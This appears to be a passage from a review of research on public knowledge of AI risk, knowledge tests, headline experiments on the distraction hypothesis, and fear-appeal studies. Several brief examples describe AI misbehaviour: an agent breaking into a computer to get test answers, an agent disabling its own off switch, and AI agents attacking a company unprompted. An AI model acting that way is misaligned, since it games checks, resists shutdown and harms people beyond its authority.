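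Tests have weaknesses too, because they can mark well-informed people wrong. One question in *Items in the AICOS Long Version* asks how to find out whether an online assistant is a person or an AI. The answer scored as correct is to make an ironic remark, because humans understand irony better. Someone who knows how well current chatbots handle irony might reject all four options. Another question asks what the problems are with regulating AI, and the answer scored as correct is that legislation can't keep up with new programs. Many people share that judgement, but a lawyer who disagreed would lose a point.

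Guessing also inflates scores. A 12-question version of the AICOS has a median score of 8, and its developers treat 4 as the threshold for a low score. Someone who guessed on 12 questions with four options each would average 3 and would get 4 or more about a third of the time.

Verí's review describes no test of what the public knows about AI governance, though finding one wasn't its aim. A 26-question test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues comes closer than most because it covers AI's role in society and how to judge AI output. Among 800 adults in Israel, those who knew more about these subjects trusted generative AI less. Concern and knowledge can therefore go together, but one can't be inferred from the other.

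### Open questions

An open question, such as "How could AI cause serious harm, and what would have to happen first?", lets people answer in their own words. Raters score the answers using a written guide. They might give one point for naming a harm, one for saying what the AI system does to cause it and one for explaining why people fail to prevent it. "Robots will kill us" would earn one point, while "Scammers use AI to copy my daughter's voice, and I send money because I can't tell the difference" would earn three.

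Two readers should score each answer separately, and researchers then check how far they agree. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.70. When two raters sorted the AICOS questions into topics, their kappa was 0.72.

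Open questions can reveal beliefs that no researcher thought to list, but the answers are slow to score, and the format favours people who write well. The results also depend heavily on what scorers look for. The German survey's team sorted answers about AI's risks into 18 categories, which Cremaschi and colleagues merged into five themes, including loss of control. The themes are based on what people mentioned, so someone who repeats a film plot can be grouped with someone who can explain how an AI agent might lock out its operators.

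Researchers now use language models to sort some open-ended survey answers. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people how AI and automation were shaping jobs and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini classify the answers. It classified 37% as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 30% as "don't know" or unclear. These categories describe people's outlook but reveal little about what they understand. Researchers who use a model this way should also have people classify a sample of the same answers and report how closely the two sets of results agree.

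### What people in three countries knew

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers asked how systems such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers: the systems predict patterns, they have developed a form of intelligence by replicating the human brain, or they follow an elaborate set of predefined rules. Respondents could earn a small payment for a right answer, but only 24% chose the first, which is correct.

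Random guessing would have produced about 33% correct answers, so people must have been drawn to the wrong ones. The brain answer may be understandably tempting because engineers call these systems neural networks, and someone may half remember the term. Respondents also estimated the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. About 12% came within five of the true figure, and most guessed too high, though few people need to know that number. When asked about jobs, 66% predicted that AI would reduce the number available.

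In the experiment that followed, participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, except for a control group, which read none. An optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. A pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced one combined the two messages. The experiment did not teach participants facts about AI. They had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

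In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign an online petition. That share fell by about 3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one, but did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore applies only to the optimistic and balanced statements.

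About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed on the website. The link appeared at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number who signed. Even so, researchers who had only asked about intentions would have overestimated how many people would sign by a factor of about fourteen.

The paper has not been peer reviewed. A follow-up with 2,991 of the participants a couple of months later found no lasting effect on their policy views. The effects didn't differ significantly between people who knew more about AI and people who knew less. But the experiment never changed what anyone knew, so this doesn't show that knowledge is irrelevant to policy views. To test whether it matters, researchers could give half the sample a short factual lesson, check what both halves know and then ask the policy questions.

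### Who has heard of the rules

Cremaschi and colleagues used the German survey, with 1,506 respondents, to study who had heard of the planned EU regulation. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. Each answer's probability depends only on the answers whose arrows point to it, its "parents", so the probability of a whole set of answers is

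*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ)

The researchers used the network to calculate how fixing one answer changed the probabilities of the others. The chance of having heard of the regulation was 7% among people with no interest in information about AI and 40% among the most interested. It was 30% among people who had actively searched for such information and 20% among those who hadn't.

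Interest accounted for 70% of the variance in awareness of the regulation, voting intention for 27% and searching for 16%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap, as interested people also search more. Awareness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in support for legal requirements on AI, which about 90% of people favoured. A campaign that made the regulation better known might therefore do little to increase support for such requirements.

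The arrows don't prove what causes what, because the researchers decided in advance that attitudes to regulation could depend on interest and searching but could not influence them. But someone might hear about the law on the news and look it up afterwards. Asking people whether they have heard of the law is also a weak measure of knowledge, since they can say yes without being able to name one thing it requires.

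### The mental-models method

A test can show how many people lack a piece of knowledge, but its designers must first decide what knowledge matters. Risk researchers use the mental-models method for this. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a danger arises and what would stop it. Radon, for example, is a radioactive gas that can seep into homes, and people who believe it contaminates a house permanently will see no point in testing for it. Correcting that belief could change what they do, but teaching them radon's atomic number would not.

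The method has five steps. Here is how researchers might apply them to the belief that an AI system must be conscious or hostile to be dangerous:

1. **Map what experts hold.** Specialists describe how harm could come about. Developers reward a system for reaching a goal, the system finds a way they didn't intend, it has enough access to act, and nobody stops it in time. Neither consciousness nor hatred is a necessary link. The map marks disputed points, such as whether this could end in extinction.
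2. **Interview lay people.** The interviewer starts with "Tell me how AI might harm people" and follows each person's own words. If someone says AI would "turn on us", the next question is "What would make it do that?" Asking about consciousness at the start would put the idea in people's heads.
3. **Find the gaps that matter for decisions.** Someone who holds this belief might dismiss every warning because chatbots have no feelings, or take a friendly tone as a sign of safety. Either way, they may see no reason to limit what an AI agent can access.
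4. **Survey how common each gap is.** Half of a larger sample sees "An AI system has to be conscious to be dangerous", and the other half sees "An AI system can be dangerous without being conscious". Using both versions reveals how many people simply agree with whatever they read.
5. **Write a message and test it.** It might say, "An AI system can do damage while pursuing the goal its developers gave it." Half the participants read this and half read an unrelated text. Both groups then explain a new case, in which an agent that has to keep a website online disables its own off switch. If those who read the message explain it better, and still do a month later, the message has taught them something.

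Expert interviews can't replace the second step. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars thought popular stories about AI distracted people from what the technology could actually do, but their views are evidence only of what scholars think the public believes.

The method also lets experts decide what counts as a mistake, which is a problem in a field where experts disagree and some work for AI companies. One safeguard is to mark an answer wrong only if experts who are alarmed about AI and experts who are not would both reject it.

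### A sample test

The draft below covers capabilities, risks and governance options. Before using it, researchers would need to try it out, drop questions that nearly everyone gets right and check that people who work on AI policy outscore others. They would also need to update it as the technology and the law change. Each closed question should include a "not sure" option, which scores zero. With so few questions per topic, researchers could use the test to describe a population but not to grade an individual. Even the 12-question AICOS is too short to give reliable scores on its separate topics.

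| Topic | Question | Right answer or scoring | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A chatbot names a book, its author and its publisher. Does that prove the book exists? | No | Whether people know that chatbots can invent convincing details |
| Capabilities | Can some AI systems run programs and send messages without a person approving each step? | Yes | Whether people know that AI can act as well as answer |
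| Risks | An AI agent has to get a high test score and breaks into the computer that holds the answers. Which explanation assumes least: it hates its developers, it is conscious, or breaking in was a way to score highly? | Breaking in was a way to score highly | Whether people think harm requires hostility or consciousness |
| Risks | How could AI cause serious harm, and what would have to happen first? | 0 to 3 points, using the guide for open answers | Whether people can explain a danger as well as name it |
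| Risks | Do leading AI scientists agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction? | No | Whether people can tell a prominent warning from a consensus |
| Governance options | Match each description to audit, licensing, incident reporting, liability or pause: (a) outside specialists check a company's claims; (b) a company needs permission before release; (c) a company must tell an authority when its system causes harm; (d) an injured person can claim damages. | (a) audit, (b) licensing, (c) incident reporting, (d) liability; one point each | Whether people know what they are supporting when they favour a measure |
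| Governance options | A law requires companies to report serious AI incidents and does nothing else. Can a regulator use it to block the release of an untested system? | No | Whether people can see the limits of a proposed law |
| Governance options | Which of these laws have you heard of? (The list includes one invented law.) | No points; record how many people choose the invented law | How far to trust people who say they have heard of the real ones |

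## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms and practical policies

People have limited time for AI, as do newsrooms, foundations and legislatures. Critics of extinction warnings argue that they use up attention needed to address discrimination, fraud and job loss. Some also argue that alarm pushes governments towards a few drastic measures. Researchers have tested the claim about attention much more than the claim about policy.

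### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, the month after the one-sentence extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a passage Price quotes, they wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that people who fear extinction cite company reports that outsiders can't check, because the firms keep their training data secret. Regulators, they say, then spend their time on imaginary scenarios while AI contributes to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and the underpayment of workers. Their example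 is a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which executives made "toothless voluntary commitments" to President Biden about the most significant AI risks. Hanna and Bender want lawmakers to rely on peer-reviewed research into existing harms.

A related argument is that frightening stories sell the product. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) criticises a story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 because it left out the prompts and human interventions behind the model's alarming behaviour. Companies voluntarily publish these cards, which describe a model's training and failures, and the article suggests that companies make a product sound scary because awe is good advertising. That explanation works less well for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since few customers want software that attacks other companies.

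For the strong version of the distraction hypothesis to be true, editors must give extinction the space they would have given to bias, funders and legislators must follow the headlines, and rules for future systems must not cover today's products. All of this could happen without anyone ceasing to care about bias. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

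*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this causal chain, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, more money for AI would not necessarily mean less work on its harms. The paper also points out that companies worry publicly about immediate harms because these can damage their brands.

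Bender and Hanna have continued their criticism. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* treats AI's boosters and doomers as "flip sides of the same coin", according to KQED. Their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) discussed a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on "The Existential Threat of AI". Part of their original case now looks weaker, because it treated machines "going rogue" as a fantasy, and AI agents have since attacked a real company without instructions to do so. The attack makes it harder to sort AI's dangers into real and imaginary ones, though it doesn't make extinction likely.

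Price replies to *Nature* that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that rules for AI have to deal with both anyway. Early decisions also limit what governments can do later. A government that sets up an agency to audit hiring software, for example, will have trained inspectors when it needs to examine a more dangerous system.

Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on those who want to set extinction aside. An emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected to a delay, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk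 at about one in 100. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made a similar mistake when they dismissed leading scientists and questioned their motives.

His argument is a good answer to the dismissal, but it doesn't show whether warnings distract from present harms. If they do, the harms neglected as a result count toward *C*, the cost of a precaution in the expected-loss comparison. Even a large *C* may be justified if the precaution reduces the chance of extinction. But if the warnings never lead to a useful measure, victims of present harms suffer from the neglect and nobody becomes safer.

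### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to participate in research, and nobody took part twice. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

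Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. In three of them, each participant read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers started with real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

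The participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers used three measures:

- Capability, which asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem.
- Likelihood, which asked how likely an outcome was within the next ten years.
- Impact, which asked how significant an outcome would be if it occurred.

The February experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and in June they used all three questions.

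They estimated each effect with a linear regression, which in its simplest form is

rating = *α* + *β* × (1 if the person read extinction headlines, 0 if not) + error

Here *α* is the average rating in the control group and *β* is the change the extinction headlines produced. The table gives *β*, with the adjusted *p*-value in brackets. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment raises it to account for the number of hypotheses.

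| Rating after extinction headlines | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
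| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. The rises of 0.28 and 0.25 are about 7% and 6% of the range of a five-point scale, a modest but plausible change for five headlines. On the ten-point scale used in June, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after adjustment.

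Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only the first is significant after adjustment. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. A contrast effect could explain this, since biased hiring software may seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction.

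That fall was clearly significant before adjustment for multiple testing, but the adjustment raised the *p*-value to 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for the May experiment. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result, which is a better reason to ignore it than its missing the limit by only 0.001. The June estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range, but a small fall is still possible.

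However, participants in June rated every statement, while those in May rated only one from each category. The May sample was also half British. Either change might explain why the results differed, so a contrast effect could still occur in some settings.

Oddly, participants in June also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and benefits. If they had taken the question literally, they should have rated human extinction far above job losses. Perhaps they gave low ratings to scenarios they found far-fetched, or perhaps they gave high ratings to any serious outcome.

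The results also reflect belief more than worry. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. None of the three main questions is about worry, but his interpretation is reasonable because respondents gave immediate harms higher ratings for capability and likelihood.

### Petitions, policies and trade-offs

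The 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi measured across the three experiments included whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development, whether they signed a petition, and, in May, whether they supported AI governance and particular policies. They don't analyse the petition, governance or policy responses in the article's main text, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines made anyone more or less willing to act. Willingness to act matters more for governance than a small change in a rating. The data and code are in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can run that comparison.

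Rating scales are also a limited test of distraction, because a person can give every danger a ten. Attention to one danger can leave less for another. A newspaper that leads with extinction, for example, can't also lead with wage theft that day. The experiments included a ranking of outcomes by impact and a question about the importance of other societal issues. These would come closer to measuring a trade-off, but the main text leaves them out too.

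Participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, while people outside the study may see such headlines for months. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make people stop paying attention. Researchers could test this by sending volunteers different news items every week for half a year, and then asking them to divide a fixed budget between audits of hiring software and research on controlling advanced AI.

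*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments surveyed individuals, so they cannot show what editors publish, what foundations fund or how legislators use their time. The review contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

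### Newsrooms, funders and governments

There is less evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi remark that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes, citing research on British headlines. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that they worried far more about near-term and medium-term effects. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers gave "a very different picture" of expert debate from the one in the headlines. Coverage may therefore overstate how much experts focus on extinction, but that doesn't show that articles about extinction replaced articles about bias.

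To show that extinction warnings displace coverage of immediate harms, researchers need to know how much coverage those harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, all on immediate harms. After an extinction warning, it prints 20 a month, of which eight are about extinction and 12 are about immediate harms. The share about immediate harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the number has risen from ten to 12. If the paper had still printed only ten articles about AI, with eight about extinction, only two would have been about immediate harms. The share falls in both cases, so a study that reports only shares can't show whether the number of articles about immediate harms rose or fell.

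Funding for work on present harms didn't collapse after the 2023 warnings. The Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Hanna's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

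Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The grants might also have grown faster without the warnings. Still, the figures are evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that extinction warnings quickly leave other groups without money.

Governments provide examples for both sides. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of powerful systems, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international processes were better suited to those problems. That is a fair reason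 to divide the work, provided the other processes receive comparable attention from ministers.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument," and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument has failed for policy coalitions as well as for individuals, because people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts.

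There is some evidence that the people who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms overlap. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analyses posts on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed existential risk from AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, discussion shifted towards more tangible risks, and most contributors wrote about the whole range of dangers. The forum's members are unusual, so this is weak evidence about newspapers or parliaments. But it suggests that people who fear extinction can become more interested in nearer dangers when the technology provides concrete examples.

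Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that rules on bias have given AI "safety" a partisan reputation, which makes some American politicians unwilling to hear about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions test only the effect of extinction headlines, so they don't show whether this complaint is right.

### The finite pool of worry

Researchers have studied a similar question about climate change for much longer. The psychologist Elke Weber helped popularise the idea of a "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat leaves them less worried about others. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test this idea, because a frightening danger arrived suddenly while climate change continued.

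Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because both surveys questioned the same people, a change in who answered can't explain the result. But the surveys were 14 months apart, so they could have missed a dip in concern in the first weeks of the pandemic.

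*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) measured worry and attention separately, studying people and media in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about it did not. A large American sample followed over time confirmed the pattern. The paper concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

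Social media data give some support to the original idea of a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after the researchers allowed for climate coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But people who tweet are not typical of the public, and a calmer tweet doesn't prove that its writer worries less. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the overall evidence for the idea mixed.

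Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with the critics' fears if attention is finite but worry is not. Readers could remain just as worried about biased software while newspapers wrote less about it. But the comparison with climate change is imperfect, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and biased software both concern AI. A reader who comes to AI through a story about extinction might go on to read about deepfakes, and give less attention to an unrelated subject such as housing.

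### Whether alarm narrows the choice of policies

Extinction warnings could influence policy even if they drew no attention away from present harms. If the main danger is a single system escaping control, the obvious remedy is to limit who can build such a system, but that does much less to stop thousands of employers, police forces and scammers from misusing ordinary systems. Legislators who hear mainly about loss of control may therefore overlook measures such as compensation for victims or stronger consumer protection.

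*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-style texts by people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and scholars who focus on present harms. It argues that each group's picture of the future contains assumptions that can enter policymaking and leave less room for other approaches. On this account, optimism can narrow policy choices as much as alarm can. However, manifestos are evidence of what their writers want, and legislative records would be needed to show that lawmakers rejected an option because of them.

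In a 2025 position paper, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch similarly criticises both extremes. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but argues that "outsized attention" to superintelligence weakens AI governance, and that both extremes fail to address who is responsible for what AI systems do.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They want policies that build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm, notice it early and recover from it. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which restricts who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and would concentrate AI in a few organisations whose failure could hurt everyone. Narayanan can therefore reject the distraction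 hypothesis and still think that fear of superintelligence leads to bad policy.

People who favour restrictions reply that resilience only helps if people survive the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would have no second attempt if a superintelligence escaped, so nobody could learn from the mistake. Some supporters of a halt add that it would give governments time to deal with job losses and other immediate harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023), Brauner and Chan take a less restrictive position and argue that work on AI's present problems could help prevent extinction.

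Much of this dispute depends on whether serious failures will start small. Hugging Face survived the July 2026 attack, which gave companies and governments a chance to learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But Amodei says that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors. If he is right, a much more capable system could fail before institutions have adapted to the last failure.

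In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban fell sharply once mandatory standards were the alternative, which suggests that alarm hasn't made the public accept only extreme remedies. If politicians and campaigners offer only a ban or nothing, worried voters may support a ban even though many of them would have chosen enforceable standards instead.

Compromise is easy on some measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting because it helps institutions learn from failures, and someone who wants a pause can favour it because it might show when to stop. Compromise is harder on open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a ban on publication would leave defenders dependent on a few companies, while supporters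 of a ban worry that nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

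## Whether frightening messages lead people to act

Even if extinction warnings don't draw attention away from present harms, they could achieve little if the people they frighten do nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly through health campaigns on topics such as smoking, cancer and HIV. They use the term "fear appeals" for messages meant to scare people into following their advice. Research on frightening messages about AI is much newer, and most of it records what people say they would do.

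### The theory of fear appeals

The standard theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Older theories could explain why fear often persuades people but not why it sometimes fails or backfires. In Witte's model, people who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they take no further interest. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

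The second judgement determines how people respond to their fear. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains that people try to control either the danger or the fear itself. Those who believe that the remedy works and that they can use it try to control the danger. Those who don't may avoid the subject or decide that the warning is exaggerated. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely, which reduces their fear but not the danger.

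AI is a hard case for this model because individuals can't remove the threat themselves, as a smoker can by quitting. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that only a worldwide halt would help. Readers can't order one and can at most put pressure on officials, so efficacy also depends on whether officials respond. The model predicts that someone who is worried by the book but doesn't know whom to contact will either stop thinking about the subject or come to doubt the book.

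A campaigner applying the theory would add to a warning like "AI could wipe out humanity," which contains only a threat. "Outside testers can find dangerous abilities before a company releases a system" adds response efficacy, and "Your state senator votes on a testing bill in March, and her office counts the calls" adds self-efficacy. Both additions are factual claims, so the campaigner needs evidence that testers do find such abilities and that the calls matter.

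### What fear appeals achieve on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. To compare experiments that used different scales, researchers convert each result into a standardised difference:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*SD*

Here *M*₁ is the average score of people who received the frightening message, *M*₀ is the average score of people who received a milder message or none, and *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

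Fear appeals usually work, but their effect is small. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.29 for attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who received the fear appeal would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

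The same meta-analysis found no support for some psychologists' claim that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones because people tune out. Messages without a statement about efficacy had weaker effects but didn't backfire. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than something they have to keep doing. Frightening messages about AI risk may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than to volunteer for years.

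Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. The effect was 0.35 for messages that said the remedy works and 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they were able to carry out the remedy made no measurable difference.

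This only partly supports the theory, which treats both kinds of efficacy as necessary. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy also did no worse than messages that did not mention it, although the theory implies they should do worse. However, the test of self-efficacy was weak, because two-thirds of the comparisons used messages with no information about it and only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently.

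The results also depended on the subject. About 80% of the messages concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for those about the environment or society. The second figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and the messages may have differed in other ways. But environmental and social problems resemble AI risk more closely than cancer does, because no individual can remove the danger alone. An average taken mainly from health campaigns probably overstates the effect of frightening messages about AI.

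There is also some evidence that fear can persuade people and put them off at the same time. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, but could also lead to defensive avoidance. Average persuasion can rise even though some people stop listening. Experiments may miss much of this avoidance because participants have agreed to read the message, whereas people at home can ignore it.

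There is less evidence about behaviour than about intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes, information-seeking and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, while supporters think they improve behaviour as well as attitudes.

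### Fear and hope in articles about AI

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested fear and hope in messages about AI catastrophe for her dissertation and posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk or to a control group that read none. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

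The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk more than the other articles did. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, or roughly 27 people against six in groups of about 300. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

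Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a similar pattern, and the fear article again had the strongest effect. People who reported more fear were more likely to support a pause, and people who reported more hope were less likely to.

However, all three articles raised support, compared with the control group, for having a federal agency regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The differences among the three were not significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, who also thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This fits the meta-analytic finding that messages do better when they say the remedy works. But Johanna randomly assigned the articles, not readers' emotions or beliefs, so this explanation is less certain than the effects of the articles themselves.

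The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that fear and hope work equally well. The smallest difference that an experiment can detect reliably is about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where *n* is the number of people in each group. Here "reliably" means an 80% chance of getting a significant result at the 5% level. With 300 people per group, the answer is 0.23. The gain from saying that a remedy works was only 0.17 in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis (0.35 minus 0.18), so an experiment of this size would probably miss it. Detecting a difference of 0.17 takes about 540 people per group.

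Johanna also asked whether participants intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both increased these intentions slightly. She doesn't report a significant increase for the mixed article, although the theory predicts that a message that moves from a threat to a remedy would be more effective. She didn't check whether participants later looked for information.

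She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had difficulty choosing the statistical analyses. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. A commenter on the forum also pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion. If the hope article was better written than the others, the effect of the better writing would look like an effect of hope.

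In a preregistered experiment on a different worry about AI, a message changed people's beliefs much more than their support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports on 2,142 American participants, some of whom read a short text about the energy that AI consumes. On scales from −100 to 100, the text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. These outcomes were again stated opinions, not actions. The smaller effect was significant only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction. It made little difference whether the text quoted a scientist or a journalist.

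### Jobs, children and extinction compared

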